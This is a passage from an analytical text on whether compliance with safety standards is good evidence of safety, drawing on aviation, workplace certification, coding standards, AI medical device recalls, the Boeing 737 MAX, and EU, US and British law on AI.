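Standards rarely state a testable aim. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks, an aim consistent with almost any accident rate. At a workshop in 2014, participants from industry, regulators and universities proposed several better definitions of a standard's aim, which Graydon and Holloway sort into four groups.

Under the most demanding definition, a standard works if complying with it limits how uncertain people should be about a system's safety. Each requirement acts as a filter that catches some of the faults the others miss. If a hypothetical project has 100 dangerous faults and three independent checks each catch 70 percent of them, about 3 faults get through. If none of the checks covers 10 of those faults, about 12 get through. Nobody has real figures like these for a whole standard, and Graydon and Holloway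 conclude that too little is known to say whether any standard works in this sense.

A standard could also work by preventing specific mistakes that have caused trouble before. This is easier to test, since researchers can count those mistakes before and after a new requirement. But the requirement may not suit new technology. A ban on most backward jumps may have prevented faults in old assembly-language programs, but it doesn't apply to most modern languages. A rule that prevents memory errors will not help a road-sign detector trained on mislabeled images.

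Standards may also promote competence. Developers may learn good practice from them, or incompetent companies may find them too difficult and stay out of the market. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. If they are right, a certificate can help a customer choose a supplier even when the standard did not change that supplier's product.

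A standard may also make systems safer by giving certifiers leverage over developers. A certifier who can refuse approval can insist on a safer design, even if the standard is vague. This only works if certifiers can recognise an unsafe design and are free to reject it.

Researchers have to decide whether to measure correctness or safety. DO-178C is mostly about correctness, so even a study that found fewer coding errors in compliant software would not show whether the aircraft using it were safer.

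### What aviation's record supports

People who defend standards usually point to airliners. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to a software failure. Daniels called the result comforting and surprising, because after 22 years there was still no public data on how many defects remained in software that complied with DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

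The record doesn't show that the standard made aircraft safe. Companies may both comply with standards and build safe aircraft because they are careful. Pilots also keep some failures from becoming crashes. Daniels mentions a Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly near Perth after a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that airlines have relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails.

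Crashes are also too rare to measure the standard's effect precisely. Suppose jets had flown 500 million hours under DO-178B without a crash caused by software. By the formula used earlier for failure-free testing, this would show with 95 percent confidence that such crashes happen fewer than about 6 times per billion hours. That would not be enough to confirm that the industry had met the usual aviation target, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each way that a system can fail catastrophically.

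Companies also differ in how they apply a standard. Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors. Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, draw on years of assessing companies in several countries, mostly outside aviation. They found that managers tended to see conformance as a way to add commercial value, and that engineers wrote many documents late, to show to inspectors rather than to use in their work. They also saw assessors interpret the same requirements differently. They think a statement of conformance is not enough to show that a product is fit for safe use. Confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details, so their evidence is thin, but it fits the concerns about design logs written after the event.

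In aviation, standards, certifiers, cautious engineers, trained pilots and accident investigators have together kept crashes caused by coding errors rare. A developer who adopts this whole system has good reason to expect a similar result for similar software. There is much less reason to expect it from adopting the written standards alone, and even less if the software is a neural network.

The record is weaker on faulty requirements, which caused most of the computer-related incidents in a collection that Daniels cites. One was the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus at Warsaw in 1993. The software was designed to keep some of the braking systems from operating until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, and in a crosswind on a wet runway it detected this too late.

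Because nobody knows which parts of DO-178B matter, a company that drops an objective to save money could be dropping one that prevents crashes. Daniels proposes a feasible experiment in which one team would verify a piece of open-source software to level D, and another would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show what the extra work achieves.

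### Certified workplaces and their injury rates

Researchers have much better data on workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. OHSAS 18001, the basis for the newer ISO 45001, set out how an organisation should manage health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required processes rather than particular results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

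These estimates come from matching certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about as likely to seek a certificate, then comparing how injuries changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if injuries fall from 5 to 3.6 a year at certified workplaces and from 5 to 4.5 at similar uncertified ones, the estimated effect of certification is the gap between 3.6 and 4.5, a 20 percent reduction. The method accounts for lasting differences between workplaces and trends that affect all of them, but not for a cause that arrives together with the certificate, such as a new manager who wants the certificate and also cares about safety.

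Viswanathan and colleagues also found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This selection effect is separate from the 20 percent.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety at 211 listed American manufacturers improved more after certification than would have been expected without it.

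*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found only the selection effect. It compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that didn't. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 percent lower two years before certification, and it was 15 percent lower three years after. A further fall of 20 percent would have brought their risk to about 31 percent below that of the other workplaces, which is outside the study's margin of error of 3 to 25 percent below.

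The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The main American figure covers all recorded injuries and illnesses, while the main Danish one covers only severe accidents. However, Dyreborg and colleagues found no improvement in all reportable accidents either. They also point out that workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the certificate, and some may have started preparing more than two years before receiving it. Danish law already requires every workplace to assess its risks, so a certificate may add less there than in the United States.

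Results from Canada suggest that the effect of certification depends on the industry. Macpherson and colleagues studied a certification programme in Ontario, comparing 346 certified firms with 310 similar uncertified ones between 2009 and 2020. The rate of injuries that caused lost working time fell 28 percent more at the certified firms. But the programme worked mainly for large construction firms and had no effect outside construction, and the researchers warn that even the result for construction may partly reflect which firms chose to join.

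Oddly, injuries that required no time off work did not fall any faster at the certified firms in Ontario. Certification may prevent serious injuries better than minor ones. Or some firms may have got better at finding light duties for injured workers, which would change how an injury is recorded without preventing it. The second explanation wouldn't fit the American results, in which cases with restricted duties fell the most.

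Older and smaller studies also disagree. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) summarises several of them, including a Spanish study and an Iranian one that found no effect on accidents. It also reports a survey of Danish workplaces that asked about two kinds of effort: management processes, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks, and practical prevention, such as safety instruction and reducing physical hazards. A score counted as high if it was above the 40th percentile for uncertified workplaces.

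| | Certified workplaces | Uncertified workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| High on both processes and prevention | 69% | 45% |
| High on processes, low on prevention | 15% | 15% |
| Low on processes, high on prevention | 10% | 15% |
| Low on both | 7% | 25% |

Madsen and colleagues suspect that some of the certified workplaces with good processes and poor prevention adopted their systems mainly to look respectable. That combination was just as common among uncertified workplaces, so certification probably doesn't cause it. But auditors had approved the certified workplaces that had it, along with the 7 percent that scored low on everything.

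The survey also allows a rough estimate of how strong a certificate is as evidence. Among certified workplaces, 79 percent scored high on prevention, compared with 60 percent of uncertified ones. About a tenth of the workplaces in the wider sample had a certificate. These figures give a certificate a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 as evidence that a workplace makes a serious effort at prevention. That is stronger evidence than the invented justification document earlier (1.19) and weaker than the clean review (3.5). The workplaces reported on themselves, so the true ratio could be lower.

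A buyer choosing between two suppliers can benefit from the selection effect, because the certified supplier is likely to be safer whatever the reason. If a regulator makes certification compulsory, careless companies will have certificates too, and the selection effect will disappear. Only the causal effect of certification would remain, and the American and Danish studies disagree about whether there is one.

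### From safer workplaces to safer products

The workplace results partly support ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard requires a similar management routine. If such a routine reduces injuries in a factory, it may well reduce mistakes in a company that develops AI.

The 20 percent figure is weak evidence about the company's products, though. A factory with dozens of minor injuries a year gets regular feedback on whether its safety measures work, whereas the developer of a sign detector may get no accident reports for years and then one about a death. Factory hazards such as falls and unguarded machines are also familiar, and an auditor can look for them on a walk through the building, but to find out that a detector misses 50 particular stop signs, the auditor would have to run it on images of those signs. Finally, the people who follow a workplace standard are the people it protects, or work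 alongside them, while most of the people a product might injure will never meet its developers.

### Evidence about the software itself

German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported on checks of avionics software for the British defence ministry. The analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it. They found no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between code written to level A of the DO-178B standard and code written to level B, even though level A requires much more thorough testing. They also found surprising amounts of dead code (code that serves no purpose) at both levels, even though measuring test coverage is supposed to help find it.

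The choice of programming language seemed to matter far more. Code in C had an anomaly every 6 to 38 lines on average, and Ada had one every 40. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for critical software, had one every 250. At those rates, a program of 100,000 lines would have about 2,500 anomalies in Ada and 400 in SPARK. About 1 percent of anomalies had safety implications, so if that share is the same for both languages, about 25 of the Ada anomalies and 4 of the SPARK anomalies would have safety implications.

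This is weak evidence against DO-178B as a whole, because all the code in the comparison had to meet most of the same objectives and none of it was written without the standard. The extra testing at level A may also have removed faults that static analysis doesn't detect. German doesn't give separate figures for the two levels, so readers can't tell how large a difference the analysts could have missed. But anyone who claims that level A code is cleaner than level B code should be able to produce data, and the only published comparison that Daniels cites found no difference.

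Coding standards are easier to study because software can check whether code follows them. MISRA C is a set of rules for writing safer C programs, which British car companies drew up and many other industries now use. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) checked the driver software for a mobile television receiver against it. The software's developers had not followed the standard. The researchers tested whether lines that broke a rule were more likely than other lines to be changed later to fix a fault.

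The code broke 72 of the 141 rules. A line picked at random had a 17 percent chance of being involved in a fix at some point. For only 9 of the 72 rules were the lines that broke the rule significantly more likely than that to be involved in a fix. For 29 rules, none of the violations were on a line that needed a fix.

Changing code to follow rules like these can make software worse, because every change risks introducing a new fault. Boogerd and Moonen cite an older study that put this risk at 15 percent per change. If a team corrects 1,000 violations of a rule and 5 percent of them point to real faults, it removes 50 faults and, at that rate, adds 150. By the same calculation, following 61 of the 72 rules would have added more faults to the television software than it removed.

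The 15 percent figure is probably too high for trivial corrections such as adding brackets. The calculation also applies mainly to teams that clean up old code to get a certificate, because a team that follows the rules from the start has no violations to correct. Such cleanups are common enough to worry about.

Boogerd and Moonen then repeated the study on a larger television component from the same company. In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), they report that 10 rules predicted the location of faults, but only one of these had also done so in the first project, so the useful rules depended on the project even within one company. Another rule produced about 183,000 violations, of which 755 were on lines that needed a fix.

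A developer can run a similar check on its own records by taking its last 50 serious faults and identifying which clause of the standard, if any, should have prevented or caught each one. Clauses that match several faults deserve extra attention in the next audit. Faults that match no clause matter even more, because full compliance would not have stopped them. A team working on a learned component will probably find many of these, such as wrong labels or weather conditions missing from the data.

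### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has the most direct outcome data on AI products. Most AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the new device prospectively on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

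Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (margin of error 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance. If 4 percent of devices with reported validation were recalled, that would mean about 10 percent of those without it were recalled.

The devices in the study had all met the same legal requirement for clearance, but they differed in risk, and direct evidence from patients helped to identify the riskier ones. An assessor who knows that a device is cleared should therefore still ask how the manufacturer tested it. The study can't show whether clearance makes devices safer, because it included no uncleared devices.

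Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger. Twenty-seven of these recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which had no obvious connection to AI. Companies also have to notice a fault before they can recall a device. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly, but these companies' devices may simply be in more hospitals, where more people can find the faults.

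A follow-up study makes the link with clinical validation look less certain. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. With so few recalled devices, this estimate is imprecise. Plausible values run from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the earlier study. Both studies' estimates favour devices with clinical evidence, which is a reason to ask for it but not a good basis for predicting a particular device's risk.

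### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, when Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS. When a sensor reading indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software did what its requirements specified, as in most of the incidents that Daniels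 describes.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Its engineers assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise and correct the unwanted movement within about four seconds, so they classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under aviation's usual limits, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flying hours, while a catastrophic one must happen less than once in a billion hours and no single fault may cause it. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

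A hypothetical failure rate shows how much the design relied on the pilots. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in a million flying hours. That rate is a tenth of the limit for a major failure but a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one. A fleet of 4,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about 12 such readings each year. Nobody gets hurt if every crew copes, but if one crew in a hundred doesn't, the fleet loses an aircraft about every eight years.

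After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It reminded pilots of the procedure for this kind of fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Two earlier events were each a good reason to reconsider the classification. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

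The FAA might have insisted on this, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In its 2020 report, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that some of these employees knew about the ten-second response and did not tell the FAA, which therefore couldn't use its leverage to get the problem fixed.

The committee noted that Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. It concluded that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a separate review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, pointed out in 2019 that rules can't cover every scenario, so an aircraft that complies with all of them isn't necessarily safe. It also found that Boeing had not presented MCAS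 to the FAA as a complete function and had not properly updated its certification documents as the design changed.

The MAX did not fully comply with standards. A required alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA might have demanded changes if it had had full information. But the assumption about pilots was normal practice, so a more honest company could have made it too.

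Better evidence would have exposed the mistake in Boeing's reasoning that the failure was only "major" because pilots could correct it. Boeing tested this reasoning in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the tests reproduced the tail movement without the false sensor reading that caused it. In a real failure, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the test pilots had a much easier problem to diagnose than the crews on the two flights.

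A realistic test would have given ordinary airline crews the false reading and all the alarms that came with it, without telling them what to expect. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one crew in a hundred would fail, about 300 crews would have to take the test without a failure. Finding a serious problem takes far fewer. If one crew in five would have lost control, a test with ten crews would have had an 89 percent chance of revealing it. Anyone can run the same kind of test if their safety case relies on a person to step in when an AI system fails, such as a driver who must brake when the car misses a stop sign.

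## What regulators and courts infer from compliance

An assessor can decide how much a certificate is worth as evidence of safety, but officials and judges often have to follow a legal rule on how much weight to give it. The rule may give compliance more weight than the evidence justifies, because it also serves to let companies know in advance what will satisfy the authorities.

Of the regimes covered here, European product law gives compliance the most weight, treating a system that follows certain standards as lawful until somebody shows otherwise. The American regulator of medical devices accepts a declaration of compliance in place of some evidence, and British safety regulators treat good practice as a starting point. Courts deciding who pays for an accident usually treat compliance as one fact among several. The new rules for frontier AI mostly call for developers to describe what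 they do.

### The presumption of conformity in Europe

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to standards. Article 40, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (European Union, 2024), creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the Act's requirements, but only to the extent that the standard covers them.

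A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European body writes at the European Commission's request. It creates the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, points out that the standards bodies could in theory adopt a document that was blank or wrong. The safeguard is that the Commission, according to its *General FAQ*, checks the substance of each standard against the Act before citing it.

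EN 18286, the quality-management standard that was out for comment as a draft in October 2025, was the first to get through this process. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. One companion document, StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, expressly creates no presumption.

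EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. A company that sells software for sorting job applicants could follow it perfectly and still have to show by other means that its training data are suitable, that people can oversee the software and that it is accurate enough. Even the standard's effect on quality management is open to argument, because for high-risk systems Article 40 mentions only the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, and the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The Commission's citation of the standard suggests that it doesn't see this as an obstacle.

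An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the standard with the Act's list of quality-management duties and found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning for conformity assessment. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies think they need another standard, but anyone can check the gaps by comparing the two texts.

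Authorities can rebut the presumption. If a national authority has reason to think a system is dangerous, it can examine the documentation, test the system and show that the system fails a requirement despite following the standard. The Act lists shortcomings in a standard as one possible cause of such a failure. A member state can also formally object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

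Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and requires authorities to make the company deal with that risk. So compliance doesn't count as proof of safety even under the regime where it supports the strongest inference.

The presumption also affects who checks the product. Some European product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restricts this option for products containing high-risk AI. The manufacturer can use it only if it has applied harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2. A quality management standard alone can't satisfy that condition.

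The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. One reason the legislators gave was that the standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
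| 2 August 2030 | Duties for systems intended for public authorities, even if they were on the market before the other dates |

Other systems already on the market are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells even one device before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without additional certification. A hospital that buys a scanner in 2029 therefore can't assume that the AI in it ever had to meet the high-risk requirements. It should ask when the first unit went on sale and what the manufacturer has changed since then, because retraining a model may or may not count as a significant design change.

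The amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. Locherer and colleagues described notified bodies' power under the Act to examine data sets and demand retraining for machinery, but that power no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, following those cited under the AI Act will also create the presumption of conformity for machinery.

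Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties. But according to the amendment's preamble, such codes create no presumption of conformity, so a developer that has signed the code still has to show that it complies.

### What a declaration replaces at the FDA

The FDA publishes a list of standards that it recognises in whole or in part. A manufacturer applying to sell a medical device can declare that the device conforms to one of them, and the declaration can replace some of the data that the FDA would otherwise want to see.

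The manufacturer still has to do the tests. It must keep the results for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and the FDA can ask for them at any time. Falsifying a declaration is illegal. If the manufacturer mentions a standard without declaring conformity, it has to submit the supporting data as usual.

If a standard sets both a test method and a pass mark, as many electrical safety standards do, the FDA can often accept a declaration of conformity without the full test report. When the standard sets only a method, the FDA will usually want the test result as well, because the declaration covers only whether the manufacturer followed the method.

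The company that makes the collapsed-lung software could declare conformity with IEC 62304, the development standard for medical software. The FDA's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lets the company submit this declaration instead of a description of how it develops, configures and maintains its software. The company must still submit its risk analysis, requirements and software test results. It will also need a study of how many collapsed lungs the software finds, because IEC 62304 doesn't cover that.

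This division is sensible because the declaration covers matters on which the standard is specific, and the FDA still judges the device as a whole. However, the FDA often won't see the underlying records unless it asks, so a hospital that wants to rely on a declaration could ask the manufacturer for the test report behind it.

### Good practice as a starting point in Britain

British law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner killed when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that a company must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

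The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, starts by asking whether a company has followed relevant good practice. Good practice means ways of controlling a risk that the HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a company applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Official codes and guidance count, and published standards can too. For a familiar hazard, following good practice is often enough to satisfy the law.

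A factory example shows how good practice and cost interact. The factory uses a camera and a neural network to stop a robot arm when somebody comes near. A separate laser scanner would cost £15,000 and cut the chance of a death from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Over 20 years, it would prevent an expected 0.0018 deaths. If the factory values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £3,600, about a quarter of the scanner's cost.

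The courts have never fixed a ratio, and regulators expect a higher one where the risk is greater, so it isn't clear whether four times is grossly disproportionate. But HSE guidance does not allow companies to use cost-benefit analysis to undermine established standards, so if scanners are already good practice around such robots, the factory can't use the calculation to avoid buying one. To use cameras instead, it would have to show that its camera system controls the risk at least as well.

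Novel technology needs more than compliance with good practice, because the HSE's judgement about good practice comes from experience with particular hazards and ways of controlling them. For high hazards and for complex or novel situations, the HSE builds on good practice with more formal analysis. Suppose a nuclear operator wants to use a neural network to look for cracks in images of welds. Existing standards cover the computer and the conventional code, but there is no established practice for deciding how much testing the network needs. The operator has to identify how the network could miss a crack, compare alternative designs and explain why further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

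Alternatively, the operator can keep the human inspectors and use the network only as an additional check. If the network fails, the plant still has the protection it had before, so the operator can rely mainly on established practice. This holds only while the inspectors look as carefully as they did without the network, which the operator can test by mixing images of known cracks into their work.

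### Negligence and product liability

Courts usually consider compliance after somebody has been hurt. By then they know that something went wrong, so they give less weight to a general record of good practice than to the precaution that would have prevented the accident.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the east coast when they ran into a gale, and two barges sank. Other tugs had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter. These two had no working radio receivers, which hardly any tug owners supplied at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

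An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors skip the same test. But the precaution in *The T.J. Hooper* was cheap and already available, and it would almost certainly have helped. A claimant would find it harder to argue that a developer should have used an experimental method for inspecting neural networks than that it should have tested a car's detector at night.

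American courts take a similar approach to regulations. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats a product that doesn't comply with a safety rule as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Compliance is relevant evidence that the product isn't defective, but a court can still find the product defective.

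This asymmetry makes sense. If nearly every company complies, including those with dangerous products, then noncompliance is more informative than compliance, just as the absence of the invented justification document was more informative than its presence.

Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, a manufacturer is presumed not liable if it followed a mandatory federal safety standard for the relevant risk. The claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. Under a rule like this, a company in Boeing's position after the 737 MAX crashes could lose the presumption because its employees withheld information from the FAA.

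Federal approval occasionally blocks a claim altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's full premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection to a device cleared through the lighter 510(k) route. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full approval review and about 20 on a 510(k) review. Most AI devices in the United States take the 510(k) route, so their manufacturers generally can't use this defence.

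European courts also treat lawful sale and liability as separate questions. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin building cracked. The EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to a harmonised standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the contract. By the same reasoning, a hospital that buys AI software could probably sue over its quality even if the software benefited from a presumption under the AI Act.

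The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, but compliance with them creates no presumption that the product is safe.

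Non-compliance is much more useful to a claimant. Courts must presume a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so departing from one doesn't trigger the presumption by itself. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, claimants will probably have to rely on other safety laws at first.

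Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over evidence it has been ordered to disclose. A development log could therefore be important evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a car brakes for a stop sign that isn't there and a passenger is injured. An accurate log might show that the team knew about the problem and had a good reason for accepting it, or that they ignored a warning. If the manufacturer refuses to produce the log, it may have to prove that the car was not defective.

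A manufacturer can escape liability if legal requirements caused the defect. This defence protects a company that the law forced to build the product in a dangerous way, but not one that met a minimum requirement and could have added a precaution.

### SB 53 and the White House Accord

Few technical standards exist for frontier AI, so regulators can infer less from compliance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

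The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to follow a particular standard or hire an outside evaluator.

Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their own frameworks or if they make materially false statements about them. Compliance therefore shows that a developer kept its promises, but how strongly it suggests safety depends on what the developer promised. A developer that completes nine of the ten outside tests it committed to has broken the law, even though it may have been more careful than one that committed to none and broke no law. Comparing the tests they completed is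 more useful than comparing their legal records.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general approach because policymakers don't yet know enough to prescribe particular practices. It argues that it is better to let companies design their own, make them disclose the evidence and give government the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This is a reasonable way to learn about risks, as long as government does check the evidence. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

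The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading developers signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It asks companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

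The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An early report might measure a company against criteria the company chose itself, and two reports might not be comparable. The auditors can use the first weeks to learn how each company works, but it would be unwise to draw conclusions from "passed its audit" without knowing the criteria.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the criticism is correct. The Nimrod inquiry showed how little a nominally independent adviser can contribute.

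Better rules for auditors would not make the tests themselves reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An auditor can check whether a company ran the test for dangerous capabilities that its policy required before release, but establishing that the test would have detected those capabilities is much harder.

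### Should compliant developers get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from some or all liability if they meet set conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 family, can use that conformity as a defence against certain claims. California's Senate Bill 813, as its sponsor first drafted it in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-licensed private body had certified the model.

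Supporters of safe harbours argue that liability alone gives developers too little reason to take care, because many victims can't prove what went wrong inside a model. Suppose a programme of outside testing costs a developer $2 million and would prevent $3 million of harm. If only half of that harm would lead to successful claims, the programme saves the developer $1.5 million, which is less than it costs. If the programme also qualified the developer for a safe harbour that cut its liability for the remaining accidents by $1 million, the total saving would be $2.5 million, and the programme would be worthwhile. The public would gain $3 million in prevented harm, though some victims would lose their compensation.

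Another argument for a safe harbour is that it would make verdicts more predictable. Juries know little about training neural networks, and two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same design. Small developers may find that risk especially hard to insure against. A safe harbour might also make companies more willing to write honest logs and invite critical reviewers, because they would be less afraid of creating evidence that a future claimant could use.

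A developer fully protected from liability has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a precaution outside the standard costs $1 million and would save the developer $3 million in damages. Without a safe harbour, the developer would take it. If a safe harbour removes 80 percent of that liability, the precaution saves only $600,000, and the developer has a reason to skip it. Tug owners in 1928 would have had the same reason to do without radios if following industry custom had protected them.

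A safe harbour would also give more power to the people who write the standards and to the firms that certify compliance. Developers would have a strong interest in weak requirements. The way committees write AI standards has already raised concerns in Europe (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), even though compliance there creates only a presumption that authorities can rebut. If private certifiers compete for customers, developers can also look for the most lenient one.

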